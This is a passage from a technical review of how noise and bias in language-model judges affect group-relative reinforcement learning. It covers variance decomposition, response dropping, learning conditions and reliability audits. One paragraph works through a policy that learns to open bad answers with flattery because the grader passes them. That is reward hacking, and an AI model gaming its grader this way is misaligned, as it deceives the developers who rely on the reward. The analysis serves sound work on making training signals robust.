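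The formula fitted the data well. Its median error was 0.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 0.4 on PandaLM, compared with 7.8 and 9.3 for predictions that assumed independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy on LLMBar was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The gain from one vote to five may be luck, since it amounts to only eight pairs out of 419, and a judge that is right less than half the time should get slightly worse with more votes.

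Juries of different models also performed worse than they would have if the judges' errors had been independent. Yang and colleagues conclude that mixing model families isn't enough to make errors independent when all the judges use the same prompt.

### Where the variance comes from

Alpha and kappa measure total disagreement but don't identify its sources. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variance in scores among the factors the audit varies. It extends the intraclass correlation, which separates only responses, judges and a remainder. Messing (2026) applies generalizability theory to language-model judges in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*.

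The audit needs a crossed design, in which every judge scores every response with every wording of the instructions, preferably several times. A statistical model then estimates a variance for each source and for their combinations. GRPO removes the overall effect of a strict judge or wording, so the sources that can change the advantages are the combinations with the response, such as one judge's dislike of one particular answer, and the variation between repeats. In a simplified form, the reliability of the average of several scores is

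$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{rj}^2}{J}+\dfrac{\sigma_{rw}^2}{W}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n}}$$

Here $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between responses shared by all judges and wordings, $\sigma_{rj}^2$ is the response-by-judge variance, $\sigma_{rw}^2$ is the response-by-wording variance, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between repeats. $J$ and $W$ are the numbers of judges and wordings, and $n$ is the number of calls per response.

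Suppose an audit finds variances of 0.04 between responses, 0.03 for response-by-judge, 0.01 for response-by-wording and 0.02 between repeats. A developer can then predict what a second call would achieve before paying for it:

| Scoring method | Calls per response | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, one wording | 1 | 0.060 | 0.40 |
| Same judge and wording again | 2 | 0.050 | 0.44 |
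| Same judge, second wording | 2 | 0.045 | 0.47 |
| Second judge, same wording | 2 | 0.035 | 0.53 |
| Second judge with its own wording | 2 | 0.030 | 0.57 |
| Same judge and wording, unlimited repeats | Unlimited | 0.040 | 0.50 |

With these variances, adding one call to a second judge improves reliability more than repeating the first judge's call any number of times. If the variance between repeats were much larger than the others, repeating the same call would help almost as much.

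Messing ran this analysis on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using 141 responses, three judges, five wordings and eight repeats. Differences between the judges' overall scoring levels made up 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's average score. Differences between responses within a hazard category contributed 20.8%, the response-by-judge interaction 16.7% and the wording-by-judge interaction 12.4%. Wording alone contributed less than 0.5%. He projects that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% and require nine times as many calls. The full design would require 120 times as many calls as one judge and one wording, and would cut the standard error by only another 5%.

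These percentages don't apply directly to rewards, because they describe an average over 141 responses, while a reward is the score of a single response. The largest share, which comes from differences in the judges' overall levels, disappears when one judge scores a whole GRPO group. Noise between repeats almost vanishes from the benchmark average, but Messing found that it is large for individual responses.

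His test on Chatbot Arena is closer to training because each verdict counts separately. It used 4,676 pairs of answers that people had voted on. Averaging three judges and five wordings took 15 times as many calls and brought modest gains in agreement with the human votes. Agreement rose from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated each answer from 1 to 5, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared the answers directly.

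Messing also checked whether the variances predict where averaging helps most. Across four prompt categories, the predicted and observed gains had a rank correlation of 0.80. With only four categories, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance one time in six.

The split in variance also depends on which prompt wordings the audit includes. In a separate analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that needs no judge, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. It would have accounted for 70% if Messing had kept a faulty fifth wording that didn't ask for the answer as a letter.

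### What more data cannot remove

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, uses the same theory to ask how well a judge can rank systems instead of single responses. A system here is a model with a particular prompt configuration. Nine judges scored the answers of 42 systems from 0 to 5, three times each, on questions from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. They also scored a similar panel on questions that Anand had screened for how well they separate systems. With $n_i$ questions, $n_j$ judges and one run, the error variance is

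$$\frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j}+\frac{\sigma_{si}^2}{n_i}+\frac{\sigma_e^2+\sigma_{sij}^2}{n_j n_i}$$

The system-by-judge variance $\sigma_{sj}^2$ comes from a judge's consistent preference for certain systems' answers. It is divided only by the number of judges, so asking more questions doesn't reduce it. With a single judge and unlimited questions, reliability approaches a ceiling of $\sigma_s^2/(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2)$, where $\sigma_s^2$ is the between-system variance shared across judges.

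| Questions | Single-judge ceiling, all nine judges | Single-judge ceiling, six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Anand's screened set | 0.746 | 0.929 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

The nine judges include a deliberately weak one, an old one and a duplicate served through another provider, so the right-hand column is the better guide to what a developer would get today. Even in that column, one judge can't reach a reliability of 0.80 on MT-Bench. The number of questions needed also rises steeply as reliability nears its ceiling. Under MT-Bench's own instructions and scale, a reliability of 0.75 takes either two judges with 30 questions or one judge with 77. Reaching 0.78 takes either three judges with 30 questions or one judge with 209.

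Adding judges can't make up for too few questions. Anand reports that, under the nine-judge estimates, MT-Bench needs 25 judges to reach a reliability of 0.80 with 30 questions. It needs that many mostly because there are so few questions. The paper's variances imply that 30 questions limit reliability to about 0.82 with any number of judges, while three judges would exceed 0.80 with unlimited questions.

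Anand did not train any policies, but the formula suggests a similar limit for training. More prompts average out the mistakes a judge makes on particular prompts, but not its preference for a certain way of answering, which pushes the policy in the same direction on every prompt.

Averaging judges reduced the judge-specific variance about as much as the formula predicts, with observed values between 0.93 and 1.11 times the prediction. The judges have to be different models, because a judge and its duplicate disagreed only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as distinct current models did. In a separate panel of five open models, judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family.

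Asking judges to pick the better of two answers, instead of giving a score, almost removed the judge-specific component. The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, although this test had only 11 systems. A system also won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

None of these figures measure correctness, because a mistake that every judge makes counts as a real difference between systems. When Anand went from one judge and ten texts to nine judges and 50 texts on SummEval, a set of summaries with expert ratings, reliability rose from 0.711 to 0.959. The rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and it was flat over the last four steps of that increase.

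### Dropping contested responses from training

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used disagreement between two judges during training itself. Their method, RaRE, works as follows:

1. Both judges read the rubric and rate the response.
2. The gap between their ratings, divided by the length of the scale, is the disagreement. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings of 5 and 2 give 3/4, or 0.75.
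3. If the disagreement is above a threshold, the response's reward becomes the average reward of the group's other, uncontested responses. Its advantage is then zero.

In an invented group of five responses with a threshold of 0.30, only response C is contested:

| Response | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Strict judge | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Disagreement | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
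| Advantage from the average rating | +1.03 | +0.17 | +1.03 | −0.69 | −1.54 |
| Advantage after dropping C | +1.50 | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −1.50 |

Used alone, the lenient judge would have reinforced C more than any other response, while the strict judge would have suppressed it. After the substitution, C has no direct effect on the policy. It still has a small indirect effect because its reward is exactly at the mean, which lowers the group's standard deviation and makes the other advantages about 12% larger than they would be in a group of four without C.

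The best version of RaRE also uses each judge's confidence. It computes a judge's rating as the average of the ratings 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, and it gives less weight to a judge whose probabilities are spread out.

Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for 100 steps on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a medical benchmark in which a judge grades answers with rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was both the usual HealthBench grader and one of the training judges, so they regraded some of the answers with an unrelated model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

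| Source of the reward | HealthBench score (%), GPT-4o-mini grading | HealthBench score (%), GLM-5.3-Flash grading |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average with dropping | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence-weighted | 33.0 | – |
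| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence-weighted with dropping | 36.4 | 35.5 |

The full method scored highest under both graders, but the simpler combination of Gemini and DeepSeek scored below DeepSeek alone under the independent grader. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with fixed answers, the full method reached 41.2%, compared with 40.6% for the best single judge. The difference was not significant over five training runs.

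The threshold made a large but erratic difference. The table gives the score for each threshold, with the share of responses dropped in brackets where the paper reports it:

| Threshold | Gemini and DeepSeek, HealthBench | DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, HealthBench | DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 0.314 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| 0.15 | 0.251 (14%) | – | – |
| 0.25 | 0.301 (9%) | 0.235 | – |
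| 0.30 | 0.330 (5%) | 0.365 | 0.362 (29%) |
| 0.35 | 0.273 (2%) | 0.337 | – |
| 0.40 | – | – | 0.380 (24%) |
| 0.45 | – | – | 0.356 (25%) |
| 0.50 | – | – | 0.374 (12%) |

Liu and colleagues conclude from this that the best threshold is 0.30 for medicine and 0.40 for science. Chance differences between training runs look like a better explanation for much of the pattern. Gemini and DeepSeek gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, so their disagreement is always a multiple of 1/9. No such multiple lies between 0.25 and 0.30, so these two thresholds should drop the same responses. The resulting policies still scored 0.301 and 0.330, a bigger difference than the reported gain from dropping responses (0.314 to 0.330). It is also hard to see why dropping just 2% of responses would lower the score by four points. The confidence intervals for HealthBench come from resampling the test questions,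 so they don't account for differences between training runs.

Other comparisons make it doubtful that dropping responses explains the gain by itself. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the whole reward and DeepSeek only helped decide which responses to drop, the score was 34.2%, barely above the 33.9% without dropping. When both judges supplied plain whole-number ratings, the score with dropping was 29.5%, lower than with either judge alone.

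Dropping also discards a lot of data. In four later runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, it removed 25% of 25,600 responses. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of these, so the filter was mostly detecting that one judge is more lenient. A developer could subtract each judge's group average before measuring disagreement, so that only differences about particular responses count. Liu and colleagues tried storing the dropped responses and training on them 10, 20 or 50 steps later, but this did not improve the results.

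Judges had correctly marked down some of the dropped responses. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear statement that they should not, but the response argued that they could. DeepSeek rated it 1.96 out of 5 and GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99. Dropping the response protected the policy from GPT-4o-mini's mistake, but also removed DeepSeek's correct penalty. Liu and colleagues warn that the same could happen when only one judge detects a safety problem.

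## How much grader error group-relative training can absorb

A grader that makes many mistakes can still train a policy in the right direction, because random errors tend to cancel over thousands of responses. How much error GRPO can absorb depends on whether the errors are random and on how much the responses in a group differ.

### The learning condition for pass-or-fail rewards

Suppose every response to a prompt is either good or bad, and the grader gives it a reward of 1 (pass) or 0 (fail). The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good responses that pass, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad responses that pass. The difference between them is Youden's J, which William Youden introduced in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests:

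$$J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that passes good and bad responses equally often has a J of 0. If it passes bad responses more often than good ones, its J is negative.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how J affects training with GRPO. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's responses that are good. The share that pass is then $q=p\,\text{TPR}+(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$, and the rewards have a standard deviation of $\sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. GRPO subtracts the mean reward $q$ and divides by $\sigma$, so the average advantages are

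$$\text{good: }\frac{\text{TPR}-q}{\sigma}=\frac{(1-p)J}{\sigma}\qquad\qquad \text{bad: }\frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sigma}=-\frac{pJ}{\sigma}$$

The gap between the average advantages of good and bad responses is $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of rewards in the group, or $J$ in versions of GRPO that don't divide by $\sigma$. If $J$ is positive, training makes good responses more likely. If $J$ is negative, training makes the policy worse, and if $J$ is zero, the policy drifts at random.

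Learning can continue even when most of the responses that pass are bad. If a grader has a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.15, and only 10% of the responses to a prompt are good, then on average 8.5 good responses and 13.5 bad ones pass out of every 100. But the average advantage is +1.52 for a good response and −0.17 for a bad one, because a bad response is much more likely to fail than to pass.

The share of good responses changes at the rate

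$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. One factor of $p(1-p)$ reflects how often the policy produces both kinds of response, which GRPO needs for a comparison. The other appears because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves when the weights change a little. For any positive J, $p$ eventually approaches 1, so Rad and colleagues conclude that noise affects the rate of learning and not its "fate".

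This conclusion rests on several assumptions:

- Every good response has the same chance of passing, and so does every bad one.
- The policy sometimes produces a good response. If $p$ is zero, there is nothing to reinforce.
- Groups are large and training steps are small. In smaller groups the policy fluctuates around the predicted path, by an amount proportional to one over the square root of the group size.
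- Training on one prompt doesn't affect the responses to another.
- Training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With such a penalty, the policy settles at a point between its starting quality and perfection, and a lower J leaves it closer to the start. Noise then affects the final result as well as the speed.

The first assumption is the most likely to fail. Suppose half of the responses are good and pass 85% of the time. Another 40% are bad and always fail, and the remaining 10% are bad but open with flattery and always pass. The FPR is 0.10 / 0.50, or 0.20, and J is 0.65. But a flattering response earns an average reward of 1, while a good one earns 0.85, so the policy can increase its reward by learning to flatter. Once all its bad responses are flattering, the FPR is 1 and J falls to −0.15. A positive J on the audit set therefore guarantees progress only if the grader's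 errors are unrelated to anything the policy could learn to produce.

### Testing the prediction

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They treated unit test results as the truth and randomly flipped them between pass and fail at chosen rates. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, with groups of eight responses and no penalty for diverging from the starting model. The table shows the share of validation problems the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, this share was about 12.8%.

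| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The direction of learning matched the sign of J, but at J = −0.1 the model collapsed much faster than the formula implies. For a prompt that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the advantage gap is −0.20 at that setting and +2.99 with a perfect grader. The model should therefore have worsened about 15 times more slowly than it improved with clean rewards, but it lost 12.6 points in the time that clean rewards gained it 8.0. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer responses, which the training software cut off and marked as wrong, lowering J further. Training on one prompt may also have made the model worse at others,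 because each problem needs a different correct program but a single habit, such as writing broken code, can fail them all.

False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J of 0.3. Rad and colleagues link this to their result that the last errors disappear faster when there are no false negatives, but that result would suggest the opposite, since the run without false negatives did worse. The advantage gap is a better explanation. At 12.8% accuracy, it is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. When good responses are rare, a false-positive rate of 0.70 passes many more bad responses than good ones. For a policy that is right most of the time, false negatives would be more harmful.

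Rad and colleagues acknowledge that these runs were too short to show whether noisy rewards lead to the same final accuracy as clean ones. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, report longer runs with a different kind of noise. They trained models to recommend films and other items using requests from Reddit. An existing method, Rank-GRPO, picks one person who replied to a request and rewards the model for naming the titles that person suggested. On the film data, the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. Their alternative, ReMaRk, rewards a title if anyone who replied suggested it.

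Across ten combinations of model and dataset, ReMaRk matched Rank-GRPO's 2,000-step validation performance in 25% to 53% as many steps. After three models were trained on the film data until neither method improved, the difference in recall was within the margin of error for the smallest model (0.14 points) and the largest (0.08), but a significant 0.83 points for the middle one. The noise mostly slowed training, as the theory predicts. But ReMaRk also changes which titles earn a reward, and the noise from choosing a person at random does less harm than a judge's consistent bias.

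### How J relates to test-retest kappa

Measuring J requires reference labels, while measuring test-retest kappa only requires a second call to the same judge. Kappa can give some information about J if the judge's errors are independent between calls. This follows from the definitions of the two statistics and does not come from a published paper.

Two calls both pass a good response with probability TPR² and a bad one with probability FPR². Over all responses, the chance that both calls return a pass is

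$$p\,\text{TPR}^2+(1-p)\,\text{FPR}^2=q^2+p(1-p)J^2$$

Two unrelated verdicts would both be passes with probability $q^2$, so the extra agreement is $p(1-p)J^2$. The same amount of extra agreement occurs on fails. Observed agreement therefore exceeds chance by $2p(1-p)J^2$. Chance agreement is $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which leaves room for an excess of $2q(1-q)$. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\kappa=\frac{p(1-p)\,J^2}{q(1-q)}$$

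For the grader with a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.15, J is always 0.70, but kappa drops, as usual, when one verdict dominates:

| Good responses | Responses that pass | Two calls agree | Kappa | Advantage gap, relative to a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 74.5% | 0.49 | 70% |
| 10% | 22% | 74.5% | 0.26 | 51% |
| 1% | 15.7% | 74.5% | 0.04 | 19% |

The last column is the square root of kappa. A perfect grader's advantage gap is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and dividing $J/\sigma$ by this gives $\sqrt{\kappa}$ when J is positive. Kappa is therefore a better guide than J to how fast the policy learns on a given prompt. At the same point in training, the policy learns from the noisy grader at 70% of the speed it would with a perfect grader when half the responses are good, but at only 19% when one in a hundred is. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb that a J of 0.5 doubles the number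 of steps is correct for balanced prompts with symmetric errors, but too optimistic for prompts that the policy rarely gets right.

Kappa can't show which way the policy will move, because the formula squares J. When half the responses are good, a grader that passes 15% of good responses and 85% of bad ones has a J of −0.70 but the same kappa, 0.49, as a grader with a J of 0.70.

Repeated errors raise kappa without making the verdicts more accurate, and if every error repeats, kappa can be 1 whatever J is. The square root of kappa is therefore only an upper limit on the advantage gap as a fraction of a perfect grader's. With a kappa of 0.25, the gap can be at most half as large as a perfect grader's, and it may be much smaller or even negative. A low kappa is a clear warning, but even when kappa is high, the developer still needs labels to estimate J. With 100 good and 100 bad labeled responses,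 a J of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.10.

### Graded scores

A developer can estimate how often a judge that scores responses from 1 to 10 gives an advantage the correct sign, even though such a judge has no true-positive rate. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, make this estimate for travel plans that have to suit several people. They treat a judge's score as the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with variance $\sigma_\xi^2$.

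GRPO compares each score with the mean of its group. Because a response's own error is also part of that mean, the subtraction removes a little of it, and the error variance falls to $\sigma_\xi^2(1-1/G)$ in a group of $G$ responses. If a response's true score is one standard deviation above the group mean, its advantage is positive with probability

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\text{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

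where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the true scores within the group divided by the error variance. A within-prompt ICC of $r$ corresponds to an SNR of $r/(1-r)$.

The table's third column applies this formula to groups of eight. The other percentages extend the same model, and the last two assume that the true scores are normally distributed too.

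| Within-prompt ICC | SNR | Correct sign, one SD from the mean | Correct sign, half an SD from the mean | Correct sign, all responses | Signal, relative to a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 76% | 64% | 68% | 55% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 86% | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| 0.67 | 2 | 93% | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 98% | 86% | 85% | 89% |

The values in the third column would be one or two points lower if the ICC described the policy's responses to the prompt in general instead of the eight in one group.

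Many of the wrong signs belong to responses near the mean, which have small advantages. The last column accounts for this. Grader errors increase the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, which shrinks the correct part of each advantage to about $\sqrt{r}$ times its size under a perfect grader. The same square-root rule applies to pass-or-fail verdicts.

The rule helps a developer decide whether to average repeated grader calls. Averaging four calls raises a within-prompt ICC from 0.5 to 0.8, which strengthens the signal by about a quarter, from 71% to 89%. In RuscaRL, four calls would make each training step about 2.6 times as long if judging time grew in proportion to the number of calls. If the errors are random, using that time for more steps with single calls would probably help more.

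Zheng and colleagues describe their probabilities as a best case, because real judges have systematic biases and most responses lie less than one standard deviation from the mean. They also warn that errors on responses to the same prompt are correlated, though an error shared equally by the whole group does no harm.

Their measurements show how easily a developer could put the wrong error variance into the formula. They wrote 60 travel plans and made 55 versions of each that changed the wording, layout or order but not the content. Gemini-3-Flash, at temperature zero, gave identical scores to identical inputs, so a repeat audit would give an ICC of 1. But its scores for different versions of medium-quality plans for eight travellers had a variance of 1.67 on a scale from 1 to 10. In one plan for three people, changing the order in which the text discussed them raised the score from 3.5 to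 5.5.

Responses in a training group differ in wording as well as quality, so this variance counts as error. If the true scores in a group had a variance of 1, the ICC would be 1 / 2.67, or 0.37, and a response one standard deviation from the mean would get the correct sign about 80% of the time.

Reducing this variance did not reliably produce a better policy. On good and medium plans for eight travellers, a fixed rubric cut the variance from 1.57 to 0.82. But when Zheng and colleagues trained a model with each reward, the one trained with the rubric scored 6.31 on the group's overall satisfaction, while the one trained with the less stable single score reached 6.50. The rubric rated general qualities such as a feasible timetable, so it may have consistently measured something slightly different from overall satisfaction.

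### Reliability pooled across prompts

A developer who reads the sign-accuracy table with the wrong ICC will overestimate the grader. Suppose an audit set covers many prompts. The prompts' average true scores have a variance of 4, because some tasks are much easier than others. True scores for responses to the same prompt have a variance of 1, and so do the judge's errors. The two reliabilities are

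$$\text{pooled ICC}=\frac{4+1}{4+1+1}=0.83\qquad\qquad \text{within-prompt ICC}=\frac{1}{1+1}=0.50$$

The pooled ICC partly reflects the judge's ability to recognise easy prompts, which doesn't help GRPO. With the pooled ICC, the formula predicts that a response one standard deviation from its group mean will get an advantage with the correct sign 99% of the time, but the real figure is 86%. Raising the within-prompt ICC to 0.83 would take five judge calls per response.

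Making the audit set more varied raises the pooled ICC without improving the reward. An audit with only one response per prompt can't produce a within-prompt ICC at all. With several responses per prompt, each scored twice, a developer can calculate it as follows:

1. Take half the average squared difference between the two scores of a response. This is the error variance.
2. Calculate the variance of single scores within each prompt, and average it over the prompts.
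3. Subtract the error variance from this average, and divide the result by the average.

In the example, the error variance is 1 and the average within-prompt variance is 2, which gives (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.50.

Pooling can distort J even more. Suppose a grader passes responses at random, at a rate of 90% on an easy prompt and 10% on a hard one, and that 90% of the responses to the easy prompt are good but only 10% of those to the hard prompt are. Within each prompt, good and bad responses pass equally often, so J is zero and the policy learns nothing. But if the developer pools equal numbers of responses to the two prompts, the TPR is 0.82, the FPR is 0.18 and J is 0.64. A pooled J can also hide prompts on which the grader passes bad responses more often than good ones. Since the learning condition applies to each prompt separately, the developer should compare pass rates within prompts before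 averaging.

### When dividing by the standard deviation enlarges noise

Even a good average within-prompt ICC can hide groups whose scores are mostly noise. Suppose a judge's errors always have a standard deviation of 0.05. In one group the responses differ a lot in quality, and in another they are nearly equal:

| | Different responses | Similar responses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true scores | 0.20 | 0.02 |
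| Within-prompt reliability | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| Signal in the advantages, without division | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Noise in the advantages, without division | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Signal in the advantages, with division | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Noise in the advantages, with division | 0.24 | 0.93 |

Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio within a group, but it lets the group of similar responses, which provides little information, affect the policy as much as the informative group. Without the division, the advantages in the group of similar responses are only about a quarter as large as those in the other group.

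For this reason, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) left the division out of DARLING, the training method they introduce in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They argue that dividing amplifies the noise in dense rewards, which can take many different values. DARLING multiplies a reward model's quality score by a measure of how much a response differs from the others in its group. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DARLING won 55.2% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, against 48.7% when trained with standard GRPO. DARLING changes both the reward and the normalisation, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from changing the normalisation.

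Pass-or-fail rewards limit the problem because they limit how much the divisor, the group's standard deviation, can vary. In a group of eight responses, it is 0.33 if one passes and 0.50 if four pass. The ReMaRk paper points out that it therefore varies by a factor of at most 1.51 between groups that contain both verdicts. Fractional rewards have no such limit. Suppose the reward for a title is the share of 40 people who suggested it. If one list out of eight names a title that one person suggested, and the other seven name no title that anyone suggested, the rewards are 0.025 and seven zeros. After the division, the first list's advantage is about +2.65, the same as if all 40 people had suggested its title.

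In one experiment with this averaged reward, training diverged after about 850 steps. But after Li, Jiang and colleagues added controls on list length, the averaged reward worked about as well as the pass-or-fail version on a 2-billion-parameter model, and dividing by the standard deviation improved results for both. The amplification of a single vote is thus a worst case, and removing the division doesn't always help.

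Noise also affects pass-or-fail rewards, even though their divisor is bounded. When the policy can't solve a prompt, all eight responses are bad, but a grader with a false-positive rate of 0.15 passes at least one of them 73% of the time. If exactly one passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65 because of the grader's random mistake. These updates cancel out over many groups, but until then they push the policy in arbitrary directions.

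One remedy is to train only on prompts whose rewards vary enough. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts for AI agents into six groups by reward variance. Task-reward gradients grew with this variance, and prompts with almost no variance still produced some gradients that carried little useful information. Selecting high-variance prompts at each step improved performance on planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding tasks.

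This filter works less well when the grader is noisy, because the reward variance includes the error variance. The filter would keep a group of equally good responses with erratic scores, and might drop a group with small but real differences. A developer can subtract the error variance measured by a repeat audit from the reward variance, as when calculating the within-prompt ICC.

### From two sets of scores to two updates

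Changing one response's score can alter the whole group's contribution to training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SetGRPO*, examined this effect in a pilot study before designing a method to limit it. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with rubric rewards and saved groups of responses along with the policy checkpoint from that point in training. They then scored each group twice with the same grader, converted both sets of scores into advantages and calculated the update each set would produce.

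When one response's score changed, the advantages of the other responses in the group changed too, because all of them depend on the same mean and standard deviation. Independent errors in the scores therefore became correlated errors in the advantages. Similar-sized changes in the advantages changed the update by different amounts for different versions of the policy, and in some cases the updates computed with the original and changed scores pointed in opposing directions.

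This is possible because an update also depends on how each response would change the policy's weights. To a first approximation,

$$\Delta\theta\propto\sum_i A_i\,g_i$$

where $A_i$ is a response's advantage and $g_i$ is the change in the weights that would make this response more likely. In the small repeat audit of five responses, D's advantage rose from +0.59 to +1.57 on the second scoring, while E's fell from +1.57 to +0.59. If D and E would change the weights in the same way, the swap has no effect, since their advantages add up to 2.16 both times. If they would change the weights in exactly opposite ways and the other three responses hardly matter, the first scoring moves the policy towards E by 0.98 and the second moves it towards D by the same amount. No agreement coefficient calculated from the scores alone can distinguish these cases.

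A reversal within one group doesn't mean the whole training step goes the wrong way, since a step combines many groups. Comparing the updates from two scorings also exaggerates how far either one is from the update that the judge's long-run average scores would produce, because both scorings are equally noisy. With a within-prompt ICC of 0.5, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5 with each other, but each correlates at 0.71 with the long-run average.

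SetGRPO uses pairs of scores to decide how much of each group's update to keep. Before training, Huang and colleagues measure how far the advantages move between two scorings of the same group, adjusting for how normalisation links the advantages to one another. With 99 calibration groups and a permitted miss rate of 10%, they would take the 90th smallest distance as the limit. During training, SetGRPO accounts for all sets of advantages within that limit and keeps as much of the update as it can without risking a reversal.

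SetGRPO leaves out groups that fail a risk threshold. Huang and colleagues set this threshold on separate data, counting reversals only among the groups it would accept. A low reversal rate over all groups would not be enough, because the filter changes which groups reach the optimiser. SetGRPO had the highest average score of the training methods they compared on ten benchmarks of open-ended tasks, with both Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.2 models.

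The statistical guarantees hold only if the training groups resemble the calibration groups. Huang and colleagues fix the limits before training starts, so the guarantees become less certain as the policy changes. The guarantees also cover only differences between two scorings by the same grader. If the grader overrates the same bad response both times, the two updates agree, and SetGRPO treats the group as safe.

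## Two audits run before training

Two reports from 2026 describe how developers audited judges before using them to train policies. One audit compares the differences between responses with the judge's noise, and the other compares candidate judges with stronger models. Together, they cover most of the steps of a complete audit.

### A screen for judge noise

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the legal and news publisher Thomson Reuters built its own language models by training open Qwen models further. The company's reinforcement learning method, GSPO, calculates advantages the same way as GRPO. Judges supply many of the rewards, including scores for legal drafting and for whether cited sources support the claims in a research report.

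The team distinguishes two properties of a judge. Calibration is how closely differences in its scores match differences in quality that experts see. Discriminative reliability is how well it can tell responses to the same prompt apart despite its own noise. Experts can't recheck a judge after every change to its prompt, rubric or settings, so the screen measures only discriminative reliability, which requires just repeated judge calls.

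The screen uses a fixed sample of $P$ prompts with $N$ responses each, and calls the judge $J$ times on every response under identical settings. Let $\bar r_{p,i}$ be the average score of response $i$ to prompt $p$, and let $s^2_{p,i}$ be the variance of its $J$ scores. The noise is the average of these variances:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}=\frac{1}{PN}\sum_p\sum_i s^2_{p,i}$$

In training, the judge scores each response only once. Chen and colleagues therefore draw one of the $J$ scores at random for each response and subtract the group mean. The expected variance of the results within a prompt, averaged over the prompts, is

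$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}=\frac1P\sum_p\left[\frac1N\sum_i\frac{J-1}{J}\,s^2_{p,i}+\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_i(\bar r_{p,i}-\bar r_p)^2\right]$$

where $\bar r_p$ is the mean of the $\bar r_{p,i}$ for that prompt. This spread contains the noise as well as stable differences between responses. Subtracting the noise leaves the signal, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\text{SNR}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}}$$

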